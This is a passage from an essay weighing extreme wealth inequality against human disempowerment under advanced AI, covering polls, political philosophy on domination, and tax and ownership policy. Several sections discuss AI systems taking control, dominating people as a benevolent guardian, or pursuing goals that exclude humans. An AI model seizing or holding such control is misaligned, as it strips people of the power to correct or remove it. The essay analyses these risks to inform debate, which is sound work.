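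Shor also found that voters disliked the idea of a universal basic income but were more open to a government job guarantee. People might prefer jobs because work gives them bargaining power or a purpose, or because they dislike welfare. A pollster would have to ask why to find out which.

Other questions are about much larger dangers. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. This question is the closest of these to a concern about humanity as a whole, but people could survive, even comfortably, and still have no influence. Someone who feared that outcome more than death might truthfully have answered "not concerned".

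Pew has come closer to asking about influence. Gottfried, Anderson and Park (2026), in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, surveyed 5,273 adults in October about AI's effects on society and on themselves, regulation, and how much control they have over AI in their own lives. But personal control is different from collective control. A woman who can turn off every AI feature on her phone may have no say in how AI companies or the army use the technology. Citizens could also control AI through elections while their employers required them to use it.

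*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes a survey in which 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This result reflects some of the demand for collective control, but it does not show which loss people feared. They may have wanted to protect jobs, children, privacy or democracy.

Pollsters have practical reasons to keep questions general. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that her team avoids technical terms and often offers "not sure" as an answer, which around a fifth of people choose on some questions. But a pollster could separate the two concerns without technical terms by making people choose between two futures. In one, everyone has a comfortable income but nobody can change how AI runs the country. In the other, people vote on how to use AI but a few families own most of the wealth. None of these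 polls included such a question.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several AI models to analyse what experts and public figures said about AI's risks on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. Human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

The researchers then compared optimists with pessimists in three debates: whether AI threatens humanity's existence, what it will do to jobs, and what it will do to human relationships. In the debate about jobs, 48 percent of the underlying disagreements were about forecasts and only 7 percent about values. Some pessimists argued that the gains would go to a few people, and others that AI would end the historical pattern of new jobs replacing old ones. Fears of losing control appeared in the debate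 about humanity's existence, where the most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals that left no place for people.

Laine's concern has no obvious place in this division. It starts with jobs, like the second debate, and ends with people losing influence, but it doesn't require AI to escape anyone's control. The study's result suggests that the confusion does harm because, if people disagree mostly about what will happen, evidence can help resolve the disagreement only when their predictions are about the same thing. An optimist could be right that AI will make everyone richer and a pessimist right that it will leave them powerless, while each thinks the other is wrong.

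### When it makes sense to treat them together

Many people discuss wealth and power together because wealth buys power. *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), by the columnist Joel Kotkin in spiked, describes "tech oligarchs" who want to consolidate wealth and power. *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* (2026), in Common Dreams, warns of a much richer America whose workers have less economic security and less "political power". The two outlets are far apart politically, but both articles treat the loss of wealth and the loss of power as parts of one process.

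Money from the AI industry paid for campaigning on both sides of a recent congressional race in New York. Sun reports that a political group funded in part by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $2 million on ads against Alex Bores, a candidate who had introduced safety rules for large AI developers and proposed taxing AI to fund payments to Americans. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supported him.

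An industry can also gain influence through its economic weight, without making any donations. AI-related investment accounted for 39 percent of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to a St. Louis Fed analysis that Sun cites. A government that depends on one industry for growth has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Amodei acknowledges that the dependence is mutual and can make technology companies reluctant to criticise the government.

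When people compete with each other for power, reducing inequality of wealth can also reduce inequality of power. Suppose one owner can spend $1 billion on politics, while a million citizens can spend $100 each, or $100 million in total. The owner can outspend them ten to one. If a tax moves $500 million of the owner's budget to the citizens, they can spend $600 million and the owner can spend $500 million.

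The same tax would do little if the main rivals were organisations run by AI. If these organisations spent $100 billion on politics for purposes no human had chosen, the owner and the citizens together would account for about 1 percent of all political spending, however they divided their $1.1 billion.

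## What makes each outcome bad, and which is worse?

Suppose AI makes the economy so large that ordinary people have a real income of $10 million a year, while the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page own whole galaxies. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Dwarkesh Patel thinks such inequality would be "hard to justify". But Mowshowitz would gladly accept it, as long as politics stayed stable and he could enjoy his money in peace.

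Two common defences of inequality would fail in that world. High incomes would no longer be needed to encourage hard work, and Trammell and Patel note that income would have almost nothing to do with merit. But Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, points out that showing an inequality is not justified is different from showing that someone ought to correct it. If Page's heirs did nothing to earn their galaxies, they have no principled objection to a tax on those galaxies. We would still need a reason to think that more equal shares would be better.

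### Is inequality bad when nobody is poor?

One possible reason is that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit tests this belief with an imaginary Divided World, whose two halves do not know of each other. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half at 200 on a scale of how well their lives go. In the other, everyone is at 140. The unequal version has the higher average, 150, and its inequality cannot cause envy or put anyone in another person's power. Someone who still thinks this version is worse because it is unequal must believe that inequality is bad in itself.

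If people who owned galaxies left Earth for good and never contacted it again, the result would be a real Divided World. Anyone who stopped objecting to their wealth after they left was probably objecting to what the wealth let them do, rather than to the inequality itself.

The main difficulty for this belief is Parfit's Levelling Down Objection. Suppose people on Earth are at 1,000, far above anyone alive today, and the galaxy owners are at 10,000. A disaster then brings the owners down to 1,000 and helps nobody. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can regard the disaster as terrible overall but has to accept that it made the world better in one respect, which many people find impossible to believe.

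The philosopher Larry Temkin defends the belief that inequality is bad in itself in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He rejects the objection's assumption that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. A world in which cruel people live better than kind ones seems unfair, even if making the cruel people worse off would help nobody.

Other egalitarians avoid the objection by holding that inequality is unjust only when people wrongly produce it or allow it to continue. But Parfit notes that many views of this kind are about cooperation. On these views, people who produce something together should share it equally, and people who cannot contribute have no claim to a share. AI that replaced human labour would leave nearly everyone with nothing to contribute, so they would lose this moral claim at the same time as the leverage to demand a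 share.

Parfit also describes an alternative, the Priority View, on which helping people matters more the worse off they are. He compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. On this view, the gap between Page's heirs and everyone else is not bad in itself, but a benefit to an ordinary person would still count for more than an equal benefit to an heir. Parfit leaves open how much more. If a benefit's weight is inversely proportional to how well off the recipient is, a benefit to a person at 1,000 counts a tenth as much as an equal benefit to a person at 100. Poor people today would then have a much stronger claim to help than the poorest people in that rich future.

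Harry Frankfurt went further in his 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. He argued that everyone should have enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If each person got four units, all ten would die, but eight could survive if they got five each.

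Patel's complaint fails by Frankfurt's standard if $10 million a year is enough. It might not be enough if the rich could also buy something that everyone came to regard as essential, such as a life of a thousand years. But Mowshowitz and his family do not age or die in the future he says he would accept, so he assumes that the rich would share what other people would most resent missing.

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson cares less about how much people have than about how they relate to one another. In a society of equals, nobody has to grovel to get a hearing or a share of goods. Once everyone has what they need to take part in society as an equal, she finds further gaps in income less troubling. How large a gap is acceptable depends partly on how easily the rich can turn money into status or political influence.

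Mowshowitz ends up close to this position. He doesn't think it matters whether inequality is hard to justify, but he thinks people are often right to fear it because wealth brings power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires did not turn their money into political power but can no longer say this of all of them. Mowshowitz also cites an analysis of many studies, published in *Nature*, which found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. A reader replied that this was the wrong thing to measure, because the danger is that very unequal societies become too unstable to protect property and democracy.

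Patel and Mowshowitz therefore disagree most clearly about rich people who have no power over anyone else. This disagreement is important in ethics, but people who own galaxies would probably have power over others unless they were very far away.

Anderson would have another objection to the $10 million. She considers productive work so central to living as an equal that she calls unemployment insurance a poor substitute for it. She also criticizes aid that people can claim only by presenting themselves as inferior. Mowshowitz accepts that once people without capital have no leverage, any support they get is charity, even from a government.

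### What people could lose besides income

Living on charity can be comfortable, but many philosophers think it makes people less free. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) traces this idea to ancient Rome. The Romans regarded people as free if the law protected their ability to make ordinary choices as they wished, whatever anyone else wanted. Slaves lacked this freedom no matter how much latitude their masters gave them. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that the Romans thought simply having a master made a person unfree.

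Pettit calls this kind of power domination. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses his definition, by which one party dominates another more the more it could interfere arbitrarily with the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes two of Pettit's examples to show how domination differs from interference. You are unfree if a doorkeeper could easily close your doors, even if every door is open. But an alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks the drinks cupboard, although the friend has taken away a choice. By Pettit's test, whether the friend dominates the alcoholic depends on whether the alcoholic can demand the key back.

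A critic could object that almost any group of people could overpower one person by joining forces, so nobody has ever been free in Pettit's sense. His supporters can answer that an unorganised crowd has no will to impose. A ruler with an AI army would have such a will, and an AI system that had taken control might too.

People also value governing themselves together. Anderson describes democracy as a community deciding its future through open discussion among equals, in which everyone may speak and others have a duty to listen. If an AI system made every decision, people would lose this even if the decisions improved. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, one reader doubted that the loss would be large, because a single person's influence in a populous democracy is already close to zero. The reader therefore thought the main advantage of democracy was better government. But a majority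 of voters can still remove a government, a power they would lose if the AI made every decision.

The power to remove a government also lets people correct mistakes. Suppose a guardian has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about something important, and nobody could ever correct the mistake. An elected government makes one such mistake every century and takes five years to put it right. Although the government makes more mistakes, people can expect to spend only 5 percent of the future living with one, compared with 10 percent under the guardian. The comparison would favour the guardian if voters were likely to make a mistake that nobody could undo, such as starting a nuclear war.

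Some moral mistakes are hard to recognise at the time. If the rulers of 1700 had built an AI guardian that faithfully served their values, slavery might still be legal.

Rudolf Laine has a related worry about stagnation. The longer a social order lasts, the better people become at gaming its rules. In the past, a society that decayed too far would collapse or fall to invaders who brought different rules. An economy run by AI might never collapse, so the decay could continue indefinitely. Outsiders could interrupt it only if they still had a chance of beating the people at the top.

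Laine admits to having no general theory of why a static future would be bad. Ambition has produced conquerors as well as reformers. Someone who cares only about welfare could also reply that stagnation matters only if it makes lives worse or stops them from improving. A permanent human upper class could cause stagnation as easily as AI systems could, so the concern about stagnation is an argument against both outcomes.

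### Why a kind guardian would not satisfy Pettit

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, we might be kept as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow thinks this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind, because we would still have owners. He considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people.

Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only when doing so was in people's interests would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. An AI that asked people what they wanted and then carried out their wishes would also leave them unfree. A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can stop it when its reasons do not convince them and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could not overthrow an AI far more intelligent than they were.

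Designers might also make the AI incapable of wanting to act against humanity. Sparrow accepts that people would need such a guarantee to stay free, but he doubts that anyone could provide it. Fixing the AI's goals would also make it more dangerous if its idea of our interests differed from ours. He concludes that if superintelligent AI is a real possibility, we have a strong reason to stop research that might lead to it.

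People who live under a dominating institution can usually try to reform it by limiting its powers or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that there is nothing for such reforms to change when the domination comes from a gap in ability. New officials would be no better able to overrule a superintelligent AI than the old ones.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning applies too broadly. A perfectly good God could also interfere in our lives whenever he chose, and we could neither remove him nor meet him as an equal. If Sparrow's reasoning is right, we should hope that no such God exists. Luck also asks whether we should hope there are no alien civilisations that could interfere with us but are wise and kind enough to do so only when it is right. According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck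 thinks that hope would be suspect. But Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

The comparison with God is a good reason to doubt that domination is always the most important consideration, but a much weaker reason to build the AI. God is perfectly good by definition, but people would have to make the AI good and check that they had succeeded, and they could not remove it if they were wrong.

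Those who think only welfare matters give a more direct reply. One contributor to the online debate *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that we bind governments with fixed rules mostly because we don't fully trust them. Every rule gives a bad result in some cases, the contributor says, so it would be better to let a benevolent and far wiser ruler decide each case without rules. A reader of Forethought's newsletter says that people could have more freedom in their daily lives under a benevolent emperor than they have now.

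Pettit would say that those people had more options, but only with the emperor's permission. Someone who cares only about welfare would accept that if the permission were never withdrawn. In practice the two sides may agree more than this suggests, because welfare also depends on the emperor staying benevolent. The same reader's main objection to AI rule was that it would be hard to align an AI permanently and to verify that anyone had done so.

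A kind AI guardian could even abolish inequality among people. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines AI systems so well aligned that they rule like benevolent gods and remove our "petty differences and inequalities". He is not optimistic about this, because AI companies would rather build AI that obeys them than AI that uses its own moral judgement. If this happened, people would be equal to one another, but the AI systems would dominate them completely.

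### Would it be arbitrary to favour humans?

One reader of Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good overall. Europe's aristocrats lost power in the industrial revolution, but they did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. AI systems might gain in the same way if they can have experiences and interests. We also think it good when children grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully. The reader argued that it makes more sense to distinguish minds by whether they can feel than by whether they are biological or silicon.

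Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about Patel's concern for equality. He thinks it makes little sense to say that every human mind has a right to roughly equal wealth but that more capable AI minds do not.

If these minds count, a measure of equality should include them. In the example of the 1,000 units of wealth, ten people hold one unit each and the other 990 are outside human hands. If 990 AI systems with interests of their own hold one of those units each, everyone has an equal share, and people have 1 percent of the wealth because they are 1 percent of the population.

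But nobody knows whether any AI system has such interests. If none does, the 990 units may benefit no one. For example, a trust run by AI could grow forever without any human or AI enjoying what it owns.

AI systems that have interests would have a claim to a share of resources and to decent treatment, but this would not entitle them to dominate people, just as the interests of a country's majority do not entitle it to enslave a minority. Someone who accepts Pettit's view could hold that neither people nor AI systems should have a master, though it is unclear how to achieve this if one side is much more capable than the other.

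Companies can also decide how many AI systems exist and what goals those systems have, whereas the aristocrats did not create the middle class. If every AI system had a vote, a company could create 792 billion of them and reduce the world's 8 billion people to 1 percent of the electorate. The company might then win any election by copying the systems that agreed with it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that people might not notice any difference between an electorate that was 99 percent AI and rule by a single enlightened AI.

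Some people would defend a preference for humans as a form of loyalty, like the preference parents have for their own children. Such loyalty could justify keeping enough land and energy for people to live well, but it is much harder to see how it could justify ignoring severe suffering in AI systems or keeping every galaxy for humans.

The possibility that AI systems matter morally therefore weakens the case against human disempowerment when resources go to beings that can benefit from them. It does not weaken the case against inequality among people, or against a loss of human influence that benefits no one.

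### How many, how long and how hard to undo

Disempowerment in the strict sense affects everyone, including billionaires. Extreme inequality leaves at least a few people with great wealth and power. The difference in the number of people harmed is small, however, and inequality could hurt most people more severely. Some disempowered people in a world of plenty might have $10 million a year and no say in anything, whereas under extreme inequality, people without capital could starve if owners gave nothing away.

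It also matters which humans lose power. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from people losing democratic control of it. If an AI system took over from a tyrant and treated people well, humanity would become disempowered in the strict sense, but most people would be better off.

Inequality of wealth is easier to undo if people keep their political power. Mowshowitz would expect massive redistribution if democratic control lasted. Without it, the richest people could be very hard to remove. Death ended every past tyrant's personal rule, but he expects the ultra-rich would not die. Trammell and Patel also suggest that AI might lock in a more stable world, without the shocks that used to break up fortunes.

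A simple calculation shows how much permanence matters. If an outcome has the same chance p of ending each year, it lasts 1/p years on average, so

total expected harm = harm per year ÷ p

Suppose extreme inequality of wealth does 10 units of harm a year, and voters have a 2 percent chance each year of ending it. The expected total is 500 units. Comfortable people without influence might suffer only 1 unit of harm a year, but if their chance of regaining influence is 0.01 percent a year, the expected total is 10,000. A human dictatorship that did 10 units of harm a year and was equally hard to end would reach 100,000. In this example, how long an outcome lasts matters more than whether a human or a machine is in charge.

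### Does more wealth keep adding value?

People who agree about all of this could still rank the two outcomes differently if they disagree about what vast resources are worth. Imagine two worlds, each with ten people and 1,000,000 units of resources. In the unequal world, one person holds 999,100 units and the other nine hold 100 each, enough for a good life. In the AI-held world, AI systems hold 990,000 units and the ten people hold 1,000 each. The table shows the value of what people hold, assuming for now that what the AI systems do with their resources is worth nothing.

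| How value depends on resources | Unequal world | AI-held world |
|---|---|---|
| It grows in proportion to them | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Each tenfold increase in a person's holding adds 1 | 24 | 30 |
| It stops growing at 100 units per person | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Someone who accepts the first row thinks that a thousand galaxies can contain a thousand times as much value as one, perhaps because they have room for a thousand times as many happy lives. On this view, the unequal world is 100 times better. In the second row, additional resources always help, but by less and less, so the AI-held world is better because nine of its people are ten times richer than in the unequal world. In the third row, the worlds are equally good because everyone has enough in both.

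The score in the second row is sensitive to small gifts. If the rich person split 1 percent of the fortune equally among the other nine, they would have about 1,210 units each. The unequal world would then score about 34, more than the AI-held one. Mowshowitz expects that most small groups in control would redistribute something, and in a world that rich a very small tax would keep everyone in great comfort.

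The first row assumes that everything the rich person does is valuable. Suppose you value only a fraction s of what that person does with the fortune, and a fraction a of what the AI systems do with theirs. Then

value of the unequal world = 900 + 999,100s

value of the AI-held world = 10,000 + 990,000a

If you see no value in what the AI systems do, the unequal world is better as long as you see value in about 1 percent of what the rich person does. But if you see value in 10 percent of what that person does and half of what the AI systems do, the AI-held world is worth five times as much as the unequal one.

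Humans need love and company and usually care about their children, so most people would probably expect a human to share more of their values than a machine would. But someone who seizes control of the world is unlikely to be a typical human, and an AI system could have learned its values from a much wider range of people. Whoever takes control could also have harmful values. A ruler who enjoyed cruelty could make the unequal world worse than an empty one.

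### Which should come first?

Someone who puts inequality first can point out that people need food and shelter before they need influence. Mowshowitz agrees that if human labour loses its value, people without capital must receive support or die. They could die even in a world where humans control everything and have far more than enough for everyone. Preventing those deaths is urgent whether or not the distant galaxies have any value.

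Human rulers can also do harm that an indifferent machine would have no reason to do. They may want revenge, or enjoy having inferiors. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks our deepest complaint about power is that it sets one person beneath another. If he is right, a world with a human master class has a fault that rule by an impartial AI might lack, since under the AI no person would rank above another. On the view Pettit defends against Kolodny in *Domination and Subordination*, rule by AI has no such advantage, because being at the AI's mercy would also make people unfree.

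Someone who considers disempowerment worse can answer that inequality could still be reversed. As long as some humans hold power, they might share it, their successors might be kinder, or other people might force them to change. If no human has any influence, nobody can correct the loss or any inequality that comes with it. This argument does not require human rulers to be good, because if value keeps growing with resources, even a small chance that people will later use them well could be worth more than a comfortable life for everyone alive now.

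This case is weaker if the AI systems' own lives or projects are valuable, or if resources beyond what people need add little value. It also depends on human rulers being replaceable, but a dictator who never died and whose AI army never disobeyed could prevent any later change of course as completely as an AI could.

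## Which policies address which concern?

Most proposals do more for one concern than for the other. A policy can raise people's incomes without giving them any way to defend those incomes, or keep humans in charge of AI while leaving most of them poor. Some proposals help with one concern by making the other worse.

### Paying everyone an income

A basic income is a regular payment that a government makes to everyone without conditions. It relieves poverty directly, and a large one also narrows gaps. If a government takes a fraction t of every income and divides the money equally, the Gini coefficient falls from G to

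(1 − t)G

Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of 0.95 for an automated economy. To bring that down to today's American level of 0.42, a government would have to collect and redistribute 56 percent of all income. Keeping everyone out of poverty would take a much smaller share, because the economy would be so rich.

A basic income gives people no new leverage and could reduce the leverage they have. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a state becomes the main distributor of wealth from AI, it will gain economic power over its citizens instead of depending on their taxes. A basic income therefore works only if the government keeps paying people it no longer needs.

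O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also think redistributing income is not enough, because it leaves differences in wealth, and so in power, unchanged. They belong to a school of economists who reject growth as a goal for rich countries. They worry that a basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum", and suggest using the gains from AI to guarantee everyone a job in fields such as education, mental health support or environmental restoration. Their example of retired people, who find purpose in family and community life, suggests that the vacuum is avoidable. A guaranteed job would also give workers little leverage if machines could do it just as well.

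### The same payment with and without ownership

Suppose machines alone can produce 98 units a year, and cooperation from people adds 2. In one country, the government owns all the machines and pays the people 41 units. In another, the people own machines that produce 40 of the 98 units, and they also receive 41 units in all, so household incomes are the same in both countries.

Now suppose the people in each country have to bargain with their government again. Under Nash's solution, each side gets half of the 2 units that cooperation adds. People who live on government payments would have nothing without a deal, so they get 1 unit. The shareholders would still have 40 units, so they get 41.

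The first government might keep paying 41 units out of kindness or habit. But if a town protests, the government can stop the town's payments and save money. To do the same, the second government would have to take property from people with a legal claim to it, and the shareholders could vote out any company directors who helped.

This advantage depends on courts that protect shareholders. If the government can seize shares at will, their owners also have nothing to fall back on. Someone with one share in a hundred million can do little alone, so shareholders need ways to organise. If a fund manager votes on their behalf, the manager holds much of their leverage. Votes achieve little if the directors, like those of the furniture maker, cannot realistically overrule the company's AI.

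People might also sell their shares and have nothing left to live on. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. Such a limit would protect people from a permanent mistake, but it would also give governments more control over what people own.

### Taxing capital and inheritance

A progressive tax on capital takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. In the earlier example of two savers who start equal and earn 20 percent a year, the one who reinvests 90 percent of her return ends up 33 times as rich as the one who reinvests half of his. Taxing only her wealth, at about 7 percent a year, would keep the two equal if she still reinvested at the same rate.

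But she might save less. Trammell and Patel expect this to do more damage than it does today, because less saving means permanently slower growth in an economy that grows by accumulating capital. They favour the tax anyway, because they see almost no other way to limit inequality.

Investors can also move their capital to a country with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel give three reasons why full automation would make this easier:

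- Owners cannot ship a factory abroad, but they can build the next one there. Suppose an investor has $1 million in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she puts all new investment in the other country, at a 5 percent return it takes her nearly a decade to have twice as much there. At a 100 percent return it takes less than a year. Equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete quickly speeds up the move.
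- Factories now need skilled workers nearby. Robots could run a factory in an almost empty country.
- New technology might let owners put large amounts of capital in international waters or in space, outside any country's tax law.

Tax havens are also easier to punish today. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow all other countries combined and threaten them in turn. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments detect cheating and make believable threats to punish it, but they call this hope tenuous.

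They think inheritance is an especially good thing to tax. People care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they had expected to need. A tax on large inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. The government could use the revenue to top up small inheritances, perhaps starting with a "baby bonus" for every newborn.

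Owners can't avoid a tax on land and minerals by moving them abroad or producing less of them, as they can with capital. But natural resources account for too little of the world's income for such a tax to replace one on capital.

How these taxes affect people's leverage depends on how governments use the revenue. If governments pay it out as cash, people depend on continued payments. Trammell and Patel argue that only redistributing capital itself would keep ownership of the means of production, and the power that comes with it, widely distributed.

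### Taxing what people spend

A government could instead tax all spending at one rate and return the revenue in equal payments, so that people who spend little would receive more than they pay. Trammell and Patel note that in a simple economy where capital does all the work, this tax would not discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction whether people spend now or later.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a tax on purchases would slow the concentration of capital but not stop it. In the example of the two savers, a 50 percent tax would reduce what both can buy, but if they reinvested as before and spent the equal payments, she would still end up with 33 times as much capital as he would. Large investors can also earn higher returns than small ones. Governments worried about the political power of the very rich would need a tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes over time.

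### Giving everyone shares

Many recent proposals would give the public a stake in the AI industry. OpenAI's April 2026 white paper proposes a public fund that would invest in both firms that develop AI and firms that use it. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes the plan to distribute the fund's returns to citizens, including those who own no shares today. The Decoder reports that the white paper also calls for taxes on companies' AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay.

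OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says people should have "real influence" at work, in markets and in politics. But the proposed fund would mainly address inequality unless citizens could vote its shares. The paper describes its ideas as "early and exploratory".

Gardels also describes a more specific idea from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Companies above a certain size would pay a tax of 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares. If the fund never sold any, its stake in each company after n years would be

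1 − 0.975ⁿ

The fund would own 22 percent of every large company after ten years and just over half after 28. It would start as a source of dividends, but if its shares carried votes, it could eventually choose those companies' directors. Who controlled the votes would then matter more than the size of the dividend.

American politicians and companies have discussed faster methods. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI had talked with White House officials for over a year about donating 1 to 5 percent of its shares to start a public fund. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, reports that Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 percent as well. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reports that President Trump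 planned to discuss public ownership with AI companies after the government took stakes in Intel and IBM. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. In June 2026, no legal mechanism existed for either plan.

Five percent of a company worth $850 billion is $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. A stake that size would provide a substantial income only if AI companies grew enormously, which is also when people would need it most. A 50 percent stake would be worth ten times as much and, if the shares carried votes, could give the government control of the company.

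Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, points out that even a small stake in AI companies gives a government a conflict of interest when it regulates them. If the government halted the release of a dangerous model, its fund and every citizen who received the fund's dividends could lose money.

Accounts for newborns let individuals own the shares. A US tax law of July 2025 provides $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 20 percent annual return, that would grow to about $26,600 in 18 years. But a $1 billion fortune would grow to $26.6 billion at the same return, so it would still be a million times larger. The accounts give people a stake, but they narrow the gap only if governments keep adding money from large fortunes.

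Other changes would help small investors buy assets that now mostly belong to the rich. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest savings more freely and using taxes or regulation to encourage private companies to sell shares to the public. AI companies have begun to do this on their own. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) describes OpenAI as the last of three major AI companies to move towards a listing. Anyone with savings could then buy shares, but 42 percent of Americans owned no stock in 2022.

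### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's structure once included a kind of redistribution. As Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten, investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and further profits went to a nonprofit. Alexander guessed that the nonprofit might eventually have paid everyone a basic income.

OpenAI removed its profit cap in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities*. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit gave up a far larger claim on profits, worth hundreds of billions of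 dollars.

Whether the nonprofit lost depends on how much the company eventually earns. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, so the cap let them take out $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
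| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, which leaves out the right to extra shares, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is an ordinary success. It is much worse if OpenAI captures a large part of an automated economy, which is when redistribution would matter most.

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held shares and share rights in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, and it had made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It therefore gave away about one dollar for every 4,000 it held, though it had held the new stake for only two months. It has also promised $25 billion for charitable work. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the foundation is now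 the largest charity in the US. The money could reduce inequality, but the foundation's directors choose who receives it.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the foundation also controls the company's board and, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, can veto new models. This power addresses disempowerment because it lets people stop an AI system that the business wants to release. But only a few people hold it, and the public can't vote them out.

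### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine want to preserve people's leverage by changing which technologies companies build. Their programme has three parts: "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize".

They begin with preventing catastrophes because they expect that a disaster caused by AI would lead governments to concentrate control of the technology. They want governments to fund defences on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. For example, companies that make DNA to order would have to check their customers, and AI could rewrite old software that is easy to attack.

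With those defences in place, AI could safely spread to more people. Drago and Laine favour tools that make workers more productive over agents that replace them. They also want AI to be cheap. If a system that can do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, a company can use it to replace an employee, but few employees can afford one. Later, each person would have AI agents that use that person's knowledge and judgement to earn money for them.

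Proposals to strengthen democracy include stricter rules on campaign money and corruption, and faster courts and legislatures, since a president with AI assistance could otherwise act before anyone had time to object. If many people still lose their economic value, a public fund with stakes in automated companies would be legally required to pay out a set percentage of its returns. That requirement would be harder to withdraw than a discretionary payment, though someone would still have to enforce it.

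Drago and Laine accept that tools for workers would only delay people's loss of leverage. They consider the delay valuable because people could use it to acquire property and strengthen institutions. They cite Russia in the 1990s as a warning, because a rapid change of economic system there let a few oligarchs take over much of the economy.

Trammell and Patel think any attempt to keep human labour permanently necessary is hopeless, because success would raise the reward for replacing people. For example, a machine that costs $1 million a year cannot compete with an accountant who earns $80,000, but it can once economic growth has raised accountants' pay to $2 million.

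Personal AI agents face a similar difficulty. If millions of people run copies of the same system, competition will push the agents' earnings down towards the cost of running them. People would earn more than that only if their own knowledge, judgement or data still added something the AI could not supply.

O'Neill and colleagues also prefer AI tools to independent agents, and they want worker cooperatives or nonprofits to develop them. A cooperative would give workers votes in the company that employs them, but its members might still vote to replace future colleagues with machines and share the savings among themselves.

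### Limiting what AI systems may own or decide

Drago and Laine want lawmakers to ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, and from serving as executives or company directors. They admit that the ban sounds silly now, but think it will be harder to pass once companies want to give AI those roles.

The ban would keep legal ownership with humans, but it would not affect how they divide it, so one person could still own nearly everything. It would also do little to keep humans in control if human directors merely signed what their AI systems recommended. And it would rule out the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose as a way to keep peace with AI.

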